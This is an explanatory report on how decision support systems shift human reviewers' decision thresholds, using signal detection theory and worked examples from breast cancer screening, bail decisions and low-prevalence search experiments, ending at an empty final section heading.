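# How decision support systems shift decision thresholds in high-stakes classification

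## What a decision threshold is and how it governs false positives

A decision threshold is the amount of evidence at which a decision maker answers yes to a yes-or-no question. Radiologists apply one when they call a screened woman back for further tests (a recall), judges when they set money bail, and claims doctors when they deny an insurance claim. Software now helps with many such decisions by scoring, sorting or marking cases, or by recommending an answer, but a person still formally decides. In this report, such software is called a decision support system, or aid, the person who decides is the reviewer, and any positive decision is a flag. Reviewers seldom write down their thresholds, so an aid can shift one without anybody deciding that it should. The number of false positives, meaning flagged cases that do not have the condition, then shifts as well.

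Signal detection theory is the usual framework for describing thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces how it passed from radar engineers during and after the Second World War to psychologists, and then to radiologists, who recognised that looking for a blurry tumour on an x-ray was the same kind of problem.

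### Two overlapping distributions and a cut-off

*Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) opens with a radiologist looking at an ambiguous spot on a breast x-ray. Some tumours look faint and some harmless tissue looks alarming. If she scored how suspicious each image looks and plotted the scores for several thousand women, she would get two overlapping humps, with the women without cancer clustered lower on the scale and the women with cancer clustered higher. An image in the overlap could come from either group, but she still has to decide whether to recall the woman. The consistent way to decide is to set a threshold, a point on the scale at or above which she recalls everyone.

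When a woman's case falls above the threshold, the radiologist recalls her, which is a hit if she has cancer and a false positive if she does not. When it falls below, the radiologist does not recall her, which is a miss if she has cancer and a correct rejection if she does not. The hit rate H is the share of women with cancer who are recalled, and the false-positive rate F is the share of women without cancer who are recalled. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F determine all four rates.

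Moving the threshold changes the true positive and false positive rates in the same direction, without changing how well the test separates diseased from healthy cases. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which doctors diagnose glaucoma from eye pressure alone. A cut-off of 20 catches 90% of the diseased eyes but wrongly flags half of the healthy ones, while a cut-off of 35 flags hardly any healthy eyes but misses more than half of the diseased ones.

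Signal detection theory therefore uses two measures, and Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion, finds the point on a bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, and gives that point's distance above the mean in standard deviations. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first measure, d′ or discriminability, is the distance between the peaks of the two humps in standard deviations. The second, c or the criterion, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks, and is positive for a strict threshold and negative for a lenient one.

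Wixted compares two hypothetical people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. The first correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones, which gives the same d′ but a c of −1. Their memories are equally good, but the second person scores 74 on percent correct and the first scores 84, because the second says yes on less evidence.

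The same formulas apply to mammograms. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives an illustrative example of a radiologist who finds 80% of cancers with a false-positive rate of 20%, and who finds 95% with a false-positive rate of 50% when using a more lenient threshold. Discriminability stays nearly constant, with d′ moving from 1.68 to 1.64, while c drops from 0 to −0.82.

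Both formulas assume that the humps are normal curves of equal width, but real data often depart from this. If the widths differ, changing the threshold alone will change the computed d′. Wixted points to measures that allow unequal widths, and to the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots H against F for every possible threshold. But a single pair of H and F always fits the equal-width model perfectly, so it can't be used to test the assumption.

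### The price that every threshold implies

Where should the threshold go? Suppose a case has probability p of being a true case. Flagging it risks a false positive, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Letting it pass risks a miss, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice once

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the rule in this form and credits it to *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). Each cost is what the error adds over the right decision in the same case, and only the ratio between the two costs matters. It can therefore be right to act as if something were true when it probably isn't. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

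The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how much worse a missed case is judged to be than a false positive. If a man would accept a biopsy only when his risk of prostate cancer is at least 20%, he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains. NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, recommends urgent referral for suspected cancer when a patient's symptoms carry a cancer risk of 3% or more. The group that drafted the guideline chose this figure after weighing financial costs and clinical harms. It implies that one missed cancer is as bad as about 32 needless referrals. Few recommendations in the previous guideline used a threshold below 5%, which implies a ratio of 19 to 1. For children, the group went below 3% but set no explicit figure, so the exact ratio can't be calculated.

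A reviewer who has never thought about how to weigh misses against false positives still decides as if she had. But inferring her values from her threshold is riskier, because if she overestimates the risk in borderline cases, she will flag as many people as a colleague who judges the risk correctly but minds misses more.

Prevalence, the share of true cases among those a reviewer sees, enters through p. The older version of the rule, which Swets and colleagues take from work on signal detection in 1954, makes this explicit. It states the best threshold as a likelihood ratio: how many times more often the borderline amount of evidence turns up in true cases than in others. With the value of correct decisions folded into the costs, the best ratio is

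(1 − prevalence) / prevalence × C_FP / C_FN.

The threshold for evidence should be stricter when the condition is rare and more lenient when missing a case would do serious harm. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) conclude from the same framework that deciding how much evidence is enough requires knowing the base rate as well as making value judgments.

Institutions sometimes keep the same threshold when the purpose of a test or the population being tested changes. In *Scientific American*, Swets and colleagues describe how the makers of early HIV tests set thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of blood. Laboratories then used the same thresholds to diagnose people, where a false positive sends a frightened, uninfected person for more tests. They also used the same thresholds for low-risk donors, military recruits and visitors to methadone clinics, although these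 groups had very different infection rates.

Individuals don't follow the rule closely either, even when told the consequences of each kind of error. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, had 112 students play a security patrol that looked for people they had studied earlier. In some blocks, calling a person suspicious led to questioning and a search, and the instructions stressed not missing anyone. In others, it led to pursuit and probable injury, and the instructions stressed sparing the innocent. The computer-generated figures looked so alike that the average d′ was 0.13. With such poor evidence, the sensible policy was to give the same answer almost every time within a block. Instead, the students kept judging face by face and often made the very errors that the instructions warned against. Feedback after each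 answer reduced those errors only moderately. Professionals facing real stakes may do better than undergraduates playing a game, but the study is a reason to doubt that stating the consequences is enough to make people set the threshold those consequences imply.

### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a radiologist with a d′ of 2 reads mammograms from 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer. The peak for women with cancer is then one standard deviation above the midpoint, and the peak for women without cancer is one standard deviation below it. A threshold at c = 0.5 is half a standard deviation below the first peak, so 69.1% of the women with cancer fall above the threshold. It is 1.5 standard deviations above the second peak, so 6.7% of the 9,900 women without cancer also fall above it. The right-hand column shows the results of the same calculation for c = 0.3.

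| | c = 0.5 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, of 100 | 69 | 76 |
| False positives, of 9,900 | 661 | 958 |
| False-positive rate | 6.7% | 9.7% |
| Share of recalled women who have cancer (PPV) | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Probability of cancer exactly at the threshold | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Implied price of a miss, in false positives | 36 | 54 |
| Overall accuracy | 93.1% | 90.2% |

A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation is small, and a radiologist might well not notice it in herself. With it, she finds 6.7 more cancers and recalls 297 more women without cancer, about 45 for each extra cancer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many false recalls a programme counts as equal to one missed cancer. The shift is worthwhile if that number is 60, but not if it is 32, the figure implied by the NICE guideline. That guideline concerns patients with symptoms and serves here only as a yardstick.

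The positive predictive value (PPV) is an average over all recalled women, including those with obvious tumours, so it is higher than the probability of cancer at the threshold. At c = 0.5, nearly one in ten recalled women has cancer, but a woman who only just crosses the threshold has a 2.7% probability. Small changes to the threshold affect recall decisions only for women close to it.

If an aid speeds up the work so that the radiologist reads 20,000 mammograms with the same prevalence, and her threshold stays at 0.5, false positives double to 1,323. Each woman's chance of a false recall is still 6.7%, and the programme finds twice as many cancers. If her threshold also falls to 0.3, false positives reach 1,917, about 1,255 more than at the original caseload and threshold. Volume alone accounts for 661 of these. The lower threshold would have added 297 on the old caseload, and it adds another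 297 because the caseload has doubled. A programme that only counts false positives could attribute the whole increase to the extra work. The false-positive rate separates the two causes in this example because volume doesn't change it.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the change. False positives rise by 45% between the two columns of the table, but accuracy falls by less than three points because some 9,000 correct rejections make up most of the total in both. A radiologist who recalled nobody would be 99% accurate. Accuracy peaks here at a threshold of about c = 2.3, where she would find roughly 10 of the 100 cancers, raise about five false positives and score slightly over 99%. Ling and Sheng make the same point about software. When 1% of cases are positive, most traditional classifiers will probably label everything negative, which is often the right answer if the goal is accuracy.

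When there are equal numbers of positive and negative cases, accuracy can stay the same even if the threshold changes. At a d′ of 2, thresholds of 0.5 and −0.5 both give 81.2% accuracy, but their false-positive rates are 6.7% and 30.9%.

Flores and colleagues prove that accuracy is the right measure only if a miss and a false positive are equally bad. Few people would accept that they are in cancer screening or imprisonment, yet accuracy remains the default in much of machine learning. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, ICML (general machine learning) and FAccT (fairness and accountability). At the third, a health conference, the most common was the area under the ROC curve, which measures discriminability separately from the threshold but doesn't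 show which threshold anyone uses.

### Where an aid enters the work

An aid can enter a reviewer's work at four points, and breast screening has examples of most of them.

In triage, the aid's score determines which cases people review, in what order, or how many people review each one. The FDA's *Product Classification*, the US regulator's list of medical devices, has a category for software that identifies or prioritises time-sensitive images for review. Triage is older than current AI. Swets and colleagues describe graduate admissions committees that generally admit applicants above one predicted grade, generally reject those below another, and discuss the rest. The committee's own threshold applies only to applicants between these two cut-offs.

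When software shows marks or scores during review, the reviewer still judges every case but has more information. US device rules list these products separately, under *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*. Swets and colleagues describe an early experiment with such an aid. Six general radiologists read 118 mammograms unaided, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer for each case. Discriminability improved, with the area under the ROC curve rising from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false-positive rate of 20%, this meant finding 13 more of every 100 cancers. The radiologists could instead have kept their hit rate and cut the false-positive rate from 20% to 8%. The decision threshold determines which of these benefits a clinic gets.

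An aid used as an independent second reader gives its own verdict on the case. In the United Kingdom two people interpret every screening mammogram, and HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* (2026) reports an evaluation of Google's software as a reader in that arrangement. According to DenseBreast-info, a breast imaging information site, AI is already replacing the second reader in Europe. Experts who advised NICE on such software also distinguished decision support from independent reading. They saw decision support as an addition to current care, while one of them thought software that reads mammograms independently could replace current care.

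An explicit recommendation, such as "detain" or "deny", takes over the most of a reviewer's decision, because it supplies an answer instead of evidence. Somebody has already converted a probability into a yes or no. Swets and colleagues complained in 2000 of programs that output only a category, based on "some often unexplained decision threshold", perhaps one that maximises the number of correct decisions. A reviewer who follows such a program adopts its weighting of errors, and if it maximises correct decisions, false positives and misses count equally.

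In all four arrangements, the aid's cut-off and the reviewer's threshold are separate. A US device summary that Innolitics reproduces describes triage software that marks 6.37% of screening mammograms, with a hit rate of 84.4%. Those figures describe the software's cut-off. The radiologist still reads the images and may dismiss a marked one or recall a woman whose image has no mark, so a clinic can't tell from these figures how many women it will recall. That number depends on the effective threshold, which the reviewer and aid apply together and which an analyst can infer only from their joint decisions.

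The effective threshold can change even when the radiologist and the aid each keep the same cut-off. Suppose a programme adds an aid with the same d′ of 2 and cut-off of 0.5 as the radiologist in the example, and recalls every woman whom either of them flags. If their errors are independent, which is a generous assumption, the false-positive rate rises from 6.7% to 12.9% and the hit rate from 69% to 90%. The joint d′ is about 2.4, and the effective threshold falls from 0.5 to about −0.1.

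## How an aid can move a reviewer's threshold in theory

In the last example, the effective threshold fell although neither the radiologist nor the aid moved a cut-off. An aid can also give a reviewer reasons to move her own cut-off. It may advise her, change which cases she sees, change the consequences she faces for a mistake, or leave her less time for each case. A shift in her threshold is warranted if it lowers the expected harm from errors, as her institution would weigh it. Otherwise it is unwarranted, even if it makes sense from her point of view.

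### Advice

In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin described a reviewer who uses one cut-off when the aid has raised an alarm and another when it has not. This contingent criterion model has become the usual account of how people work with yes-or-no advice, according to Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. The model needs no new theory, because the standard formula for the best threshold still applies when the prevalence is replaced with the probability of a true case given the aid's output, as Douer and Meyer (2019) do in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*.

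Suppose half of all cases are true ones, both errors cost the same, and the reviewer has a d′ of 2. The aid raises an alarm in 80% of true cases and 20% of the others, and its errors are independent of hers. After an alarm, the probability of a true case is 80% before she has looked at anything. The best likelihood ratio at her threshold is then 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so she should flag even when what she sees is up to four times as typical of a case without the condition. Taking the natural logarithm and dividing by d′ gives the position on the evidence scale:

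c after an alarm = ln(0.25) / 2 = −0.69

c after silence = ln(4) / 2 = +0.69

The joint results follow from formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025). Among cases without the condition, the reviewer flags 38% of those with an alarm and 4.5% of those without one. Her overall false-positive rate falls from 15.9% when she works alone to 11.2% with the aid, and her hit rate rises from 84.1% to 88.8%. An analyst who computed c from these overall rates would get exactly zero, the same as before the aid, even though she now uses a nonzero threshold for every case.

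Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, point out that the best gap between the reviewer's cut-offs after an alarm and after silence, expressed in likelihood ratios, depends only on how informative the aid is. Prevalence and the relative harm of each error move both cut-offs together. In their example, a miss is twice as bad as a false positive, and the reviewer and the aid each have a d′ of 1. The best cut-off is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alarm and +0.31 after silence. A weaker reviewer should move her cut-off further on the evidence scale, because her own evidence is less informative.

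The reviewer's best cut-offs also depend on where the vendor has set the aid's cut-off. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues note in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that manufacturers or users can easily change this setting because it is only a number. Suppose an update lowers the aid's cut-off so that it catches 90% of true cases and raises false alarms in 34.4% of the others, while its discriminability stays the same. An alarm is now weaker evidence of a true case, and silence is stronger evidence against one, so both of the reviewer's cut-offs should rise.

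| | Old setting | New setting, reviewer adjusts | New setting, reviewer doesn't adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off after an alarm | −0.69 | −0.48 | −0.69 |
| Cut-off after silence | +0.69 | +0.94 | +0.69 |
| Joint hit rate | 88.8% | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| Joint false-positive rate | 11.2% | 12.1% | 16.0% |

A reviewer who doesn't hear about the update will probably keep getting the results in the right-hand column, at least for a while. Her false positives rise by more than 40% even though she has done nothing differently.

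How far a reviewer should defer to an aid depends on how good the aid is. Meyer and Kuchar model a reviewer who spreads her cut-offs too far apart or not far enough. If the aid's d′ is half of hers, even perfect use gains her very little, and trusting it too much can leave her worse off than working alone. If the aid is three times as good as she is, the danger is trusting it too little. In experiments, people usually move their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough. These calculations assume that the aid's errors are independent of the reviewer's. If the aid tends to go wrong on the same cases as she does, an alarm is weaker evidence than its hit rate suggests, and she should shift her cut-offs less.

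### Case mix

Triage works like an alarm system in which nobody reviews the cases that don't set off the alarm. If software clears 6,000 of 10,000 cases, including 3 of the 60 true cases, the reviewer gets the remaining 4,000, of which 57 are true. The prevalence in her caseload is then 1.4% instead of 0.6%. With a d′ of 2, the standard formula gives a best threshold that is 0.44 lower. Whether she should lower her threshold depends on what the software based its decisions on.

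The odds that a case is a true one are the product of three numbers: the odds in the original 10,000, the likelihood ratio of the evidence that the reviewer sees, and a likelihood ratio for passing triage. The third is the rate at which true cases pass divided by the rate at which others pass, *among cases that show the same evidence*. In the example, 95% of true cases and about 40% of the others pass. If the software uses information that the reviewer lacks and that is independent of hers, the third number is therefore about 2.4, and she should flag on less evidence. But if the software uses the same evidence and gets nothing more out of it than she does, the third number is 1. For example, removing the obviously clear images does not make a faint shadow in a remaining image more likely to be a tumour.

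Prevalence rises in both situations, so the rise alone is misleading. When the software uses the same evidence as the reviewer, it removes only cases she would have dismissed anyway. The remaining healthy cases look more suspicious on average, so suspicious-looking evidence is a weaker sign of disease than before, and this exactly cancels the effect of the higher prevalence.

The table below is for a reviewer whose threshold was 0.5 before triage, so a reduction of 0.44 lowers it to 0.06. "Same evidence" means that every case the software clears lies well below both thresholds.

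| | No triage, threshold 0.5 | New information, threshold 0.06 | Same evidence, threshold 0.5 | Same evidence, threshold 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Hits, of 60 | 41 | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| False positives | 664 | 567 | 664 | 1,430 |
| False-positive rate among reviewed cases | 6.7% | 14.4% | 16.8% | 36.3% |

With new information and a lower threshold, the reviewer finds more true cases and raises fewer false positives than before. Her false-positive rate still more than doubles, so that rate alone would wrongly suggest that she had become careless. With the same evidence and an unchanged threshold, the rate rises even more, although she flags exactly the same people as before. Botzer and colleagues explain that an aid's hit and false-positive rates don't depend on prevalence, but are stable only while the distributions of true cases and other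 cases stay the same. This condition also applies to a human reviewer, and triage changes those distributions.

The right-hand column shows the unwarranted shift. The reviewer has heard that her caseload contains a higher share of true cases, so she flags more readily, although the software gave her no new information. She raises about 95 additional false positives for each additional true case she flags, while her old threshold implied she would accept 61 at the margin.

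Most real triage presumably falls in between, because the software and the radiologist use the same image but detect slightly different features in it. The warranted reduction is then between 0 and 0.44, and the reviewer can't work it out from the prevalence. Kantner and colleagues describe a model in which people misplace a criterion because they misjudge the base rate, the costs, or how closely the other cases resemble the targets. Triage changes the base rate and the resemblance at the same time.

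### The cost of overruling the aid

Advice may also change what a reviewer stands to lose. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who has some private information, receives a recommendation and then decides. Their main example is a judge who must choose whether to jail or release a defendant. The judge and the institution agree about the cost of a false positive and the cost of a miss. But the judge also expects an extra penalty for an error that went against the recommendation. Call this penalty D_miss when she ignored a recommendation to flag and missed a true case, and D_FP when she flagged against advice and was wrong. She should then flag, from her own point of view, when the probability p of a true case exceeds

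C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN + D_miss) after a recommendation to flag, and

(C_FP + D_FP) / (C_FP + C_FN + D_FP) after a recommendation not to flag.

If a miss is four times as bad as a false positive, her threshold without penalties is 20%. A penalty D_miss as large as the harm of the miss lowers it to 11% after a recommendation to flag. A penalty D_FP as large as the harm of the false positive raises it to 33% after a recommendation not to flag. The probability p already includes what she learned from the recommendation, so these shifts are in addition to the response that the advice warrants. In the earlier example, with even odds, a penalty that makes a miss twice as bad moves the cut-off after an alarm from −0.69 to −1.04. She then flags 52% of the healthy cases with an alarm, up from 38%.

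McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect such penalties. The first is loss aversion, since people may treat the recommended action as a reference point and feel a loss relative to it more strongly than an equal gain. The second is institutional, since bad outcomes attract audits and lawsuits, and ignoring a warning looks bad in hindsight. This second reason suggests that the two penalties are unequal. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have to deal with an insurer, while one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a malpractice suit. A judge may be held responsible for releasing a defendant who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have behaved well. Where D_miss is large and D_FP is close to zero, an aid will increase the total number of flags, even if it recommends flagging no more often than the reviewer did on her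 own.

The effect is strongest in hard cases. The penalty doesn't affect a reviewer who is certain of the answer, because she doesn't expect to be wrong. When she is likely to be wrong whatever she decides, following the recommendation may become her main consideration. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the penalties grow, reviewers follow the recommendation more often and the institution's expected losses rise or stay the same. They also prove that in some settings any recommendation leaves the institution worse off than none. This couldn't happen without penalties, because a reviewer who understood the recommendation could always ignore it.

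How much of this occurs in practice depends on the size of the penalties, which the model doesn't specify. It is also hard to infer from records of decisions, because reviewers who follow advice for its information and reviewers who follow it to avoid penalties will agree with the aid in much the same cases. The model does separate the two motives when the reviewer already sees a risk score and the recommendation is computed from that score. The recommendation then adds no information, so any effect it has on her threshold must come from the penalties.

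The reviewer's unwarranted shift is a reasonable response to her incentives, so more training would be a poorly suited remedy. McLaughlin and Spiess instead consider changing the advice. The aid could make fewer recommendations to flag when the reviewer faces a high penalty for overruling them, or give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. If she faces no penalty when the aid gives no recommendation, some policy for giving advice lets the reviewer and aid together do at least as well as the better of the two alone.

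### Time

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes people who oversee AI systems as accumulating evidence until they have enough to warrant intervening. In psychologists' simplest formal model of this process, a reviewer keeps a running tally of the evidence for and against flagging a case. She flags the case if the tally reaches an upper bound and passes it if the tally reaches a lower one. The farther apart the bounds are, the slower and more accurate she is.

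Cutting the time for each case first lowers discriminability. Meyer and Kuchar combine two independent sources of evidence by taking the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. If the two halves of a reading count as such sources, of equal strength, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 would have a d′ of 1.41 after half the time. With even odds and equally serious errors, her false-positive and miss rates would both rise from 16% to 24%. Later looks at an image probably add less than earlier ones, so the real loss may be smaller.

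A reviewer who is less able to tell cases apart should give advice more weight. At a d′ of 1.41, the best cut-offs after an alarm and after silence move from ±0.69 to ±0.98, and of the healthy cases that trigger an alarm, the reviewer flags 61% instead of 38%. This shift is warranted given the time she has. Halving her time may still have been a bad decision, and whoever made it was probably thinking about throughput, not thresholds.

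The bounds explain how a reviewer can end up approving whatever the aid recommends without any lapse of attention. Suppose she starts from even odds and normally stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 for either answer, so she is wrong about once in twenty decisions. An alarm from the aid in the example takes her to 4 to 1 at once, and she must find the remaining evidence herself. If a growing caseload makes her lower her bound to 4 to 1, the alarm alone is enough to reach it, and she has no reason to open the file.

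The two bounds also need not be equally far away. If a reviewer can accept a recommendation with a click but must write a paragraph to overrule it, overruling takes longer, which matters more when she is behind. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward accepting an AI system's outputs quickly. Time pressure therefore pushes decisions towards whichever answer is the default or is quicker to justify, which varies by workplace. It would lead to more denials where the software has already drafted the denial letter, and fewer flags where a case closes automatically unless someone acts. In theory, then, time pressure need not always lower thresholds.

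### Looking for the aid's errors

So far the reviewer has been judging whether a case is a true one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to judging whether the aid has made an error. Discriminability is how well the reviewer can tell the aid's errors from its correct outputs, and the criterion is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives. They argue that oversight can't be effective unless people detect errors reliably. Characteristics of the task, the system and the person can affect either quantity, so oversight may fail because she couldn't see the errors or because she saw signs of them and didn't report them.

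The same reviewer can look lenient when judged by how readily she flags cases and strict when judged by how readily she overrules the aid. The reviewer with cut-offs of −0.69 and +0.69 flags readily after an alarm, but she overrules only 62% of the aid's errors, along with 4.5% of its correct outputs. These rates correspond to a criterion of +0.69 for reporting an error, which is optimal when the aid is wrong 20% of the time. If the aid were wrong only 5% of the time, her best criterion would be +1.47 and she would catch just 32% of its errors. As aids improve, a reviewer who uses the best criterion will therefore correct a smaller share of the remaining errors, unless institutions give her better evidence or treat an uncorrected error as worse than a needless correction.

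Langer and colleagues also extend the framework to unfair outputs. Counting hits and false positives requires knowing which outputs were unfair, so someone must first choose a standard of fairness. A biopsy or a later cancer diagnosis can usually show whether a mammogram was read correctly, but no comparable test exists for a disputed claim about fairness. Two overseers with different standards could each look biased by the other's standard.

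### Reading c as a standard of evidence

The measure c is computed from a hit rate and a false-positive rate, and things other than a person's standard of evidence can change those rates. A lower c therefore may not mean that the person needs less evidence to say yes, although Benk and Miller (2026) interpret it that way in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*.

Triage can make a reviewer's threshold appear to shift when it hasn't. In the example where the software used the reviewer's own evidence, she kept her threshold at 0.5, but an analyst who had only the 4,000 reviewed cases would compute a criterion c of 0.18.

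Partial deference can also look like a threshold shift. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any tendency to agree with the aid will produce a different c after alarms than after silence. In one strategy they model, a reviewer sticks to her own judgement but tosses a coin whenever she and the aid disagree. With a d′ of 2, a fixed threshold of zero and the aid from the first example, she flags 92% of the true cases with an alarm and 58% of the other cases with an alarm. The formula gives a c of −0.80 after alarms and +0.80 after silence, a bigger apparent shift than the contingent criterion model prescribes. However, her discriminability within each group falls to 1.2, whereas it would stay at 2 if she had really moved her cut-offs.

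An aid may also alter what the reviewer perceives. Suppose a mark on an x-ray makes the tissue under it look more suspicious, whether or not there is a tumour. If the distributions of perceived suspicion for tissue with and without a tumour both move up by 0.3, the hit rate and the false-positive rate change exactly as they would if the threshold had dropped by 0.3, so we can't distinguish the two cases from these rates alone. *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable* treats a cue's effect on perception as separate from its effect on the threshold. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment in which people seemed to have different ROC curves with and without an alert, perhaps because they looked more carefully when there was an alert.

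The shape of the evidence distribution also affects estimates of a reviewer's threshold. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies signal detection theory to workers who label posts as bullying or harassment, and warns that the usual model will estimate the wrong threshold if the evidence distribution has three peaks instead of two. It also distinguishes the cut-off on the evidence scale from the probability threshold that the cut-off implies.

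That last distinction can reverse the meaning of a shift. For the reviewer whose triage software did have new information, a case exactly at her threshold of 0.5 had a 1.6% probability of being a true one before triage. If she keeps c at 0.5 after triage, the probability at the threshold is 3.8%, so she requires more than twice the probability before she flags anyone. To keep flagging at 1.6%, she has to lower c to 0.06.

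## Laboratory experiments on rare targets, advice and time limits

In theory, a reviewer should demand more evidence when true cases are rare, and triage can change how rare they are in her caseload. Experimenters know the right answer to every case and control how many true cases each person sees, so they can test whether people do demand more evidence when true cases are rare. They can also vary an aid's advice while keeping the cases the same.

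### Rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran a visual search experiment with airport baggage screening in mind. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, as Kunar (2022) reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Many later experiments found the same pattern, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

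A stricter threshold could explain the effect, but people who rarely find anything may also stop looking sooner and miss targets they never looked at. Early stopping lowers the hit rate but reduces false positives much less than a stricter threshold does, so it should show up as lower discriminability. Some people may also press the "absent" key out of habit, but Kunar notes that much of the effect remains when people can correct these mistakes.

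*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 1–30% of images against one with targets in 40–60%. The results mostly fit a stricter threshold when targets are rare. Thresholds were stricter by a Hedges' g of 1.80, while d′ showed no reliable change. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, so if people's values of c had a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, a g of 1.80 would mean that c rose by 0.54.

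The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size. Caruso and colleagues predict that a new study could find a shift anywhere from 0.1 to 3.5. Smaller studies found larger shifts, perhaps because small studies with weak results went unpublished, but Caruso and colleagues think differences between tasks are the more likely reason. They left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the publications reported too little data. The shift did not differ significantly between professionals and novices.

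These experiments are a poor guide to triage because the prevalences they compare are much further apart. In most of the low-prevalence conditions, 2–5% of images had targets, and prevalence in the comparison condition was at least 25 percentage points higher. The threshold shift grew by about 0.05 of g for each extra percentage point of difference. Extending that linear trend to the earlier triage example, in which prevalence rises from 0.6% to 1.4%, predicts almost no change in the threshold. But the formula for the best threshold uses odds, which more than double in that example. These experiments don't show whether the percentage-point difference or the change in odds would better predict a reviewer's response.

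### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at a large teaching hospital over nine months. This raised prevalence only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

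The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that colleagues had missed in the clinic. The false-positive rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), as expected if the threshold had shifted, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Applying the standard formulas to these averages gives a c of +0.16 and a d′ of 1.37 in the clinic, and a c of −0.28 and a d′ of 1.79 in the laboratory. Because d′ also differs, a threshold shift probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the two settings. The radiologists may have searched more thoroughly in the laboratory. Part of the gap in d′ may also be an artefact, because Evans and colleagues treated all 14 radiologists in the clinic as one observer, and mixing people with different thresholds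 lowers the computed d′.

The extra misses in the clinic don't show that the radiologists' threshold there was too strict. Going from 50% prevalence to 1% multiplies the best likelihood-ratio threshold by 99. With a d′ of 1.6, the best c would rise by about 2.9 if the consequences of errors stayed the same. The radiologists' c rose by 0.44, so on this calculation they adjusted far too little. But the consequences did not stay the same, since no patient could come to harm in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues consider caution about rare events sensible in most of life but worry that it isn't in cancer screening. Their error rates can't settle that without a judgment of how bad a missed cancer is.

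### What feedback does

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every case whether they had been right. The difference was about one unit of g, with a wide margin of error (0.08 to 1.86). Summary feedback after each block of cases made no detectable difference, but only one publication had tested it.

When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that "absent" was the right answer, which teaches people that targets are rare. Without feedback, they have only their own answers to go by, and a long run of "absent" may make them wonder whether they are overlooking something. In some classification tasks without feedback, people become more lenient as a category gets rarer and start to include borderline cases that they used to leave out. Caruso and colleagues also describe an experiment on matching unfamiliar faces in which low prevalence changed people's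 answers only when they received feedback. In another, on identifying cancerous blood cells, experts and novices both became stricter with feedback, and neither group shifted significantly without it.

Few reviewers learn the right answer after each case, so experiments with constant feedback probably overstate how much prevalence affects thresholds at work. The feedback reviewers do get may also be one-sided. In a mammography task with rare cancers, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer, which reversed the usual effect of low prevalence. A hospital that tells its radiologists about every missed cancer but never about false recalls might lower their thresholds even without decision support software.

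### Recommendations and the average threshold

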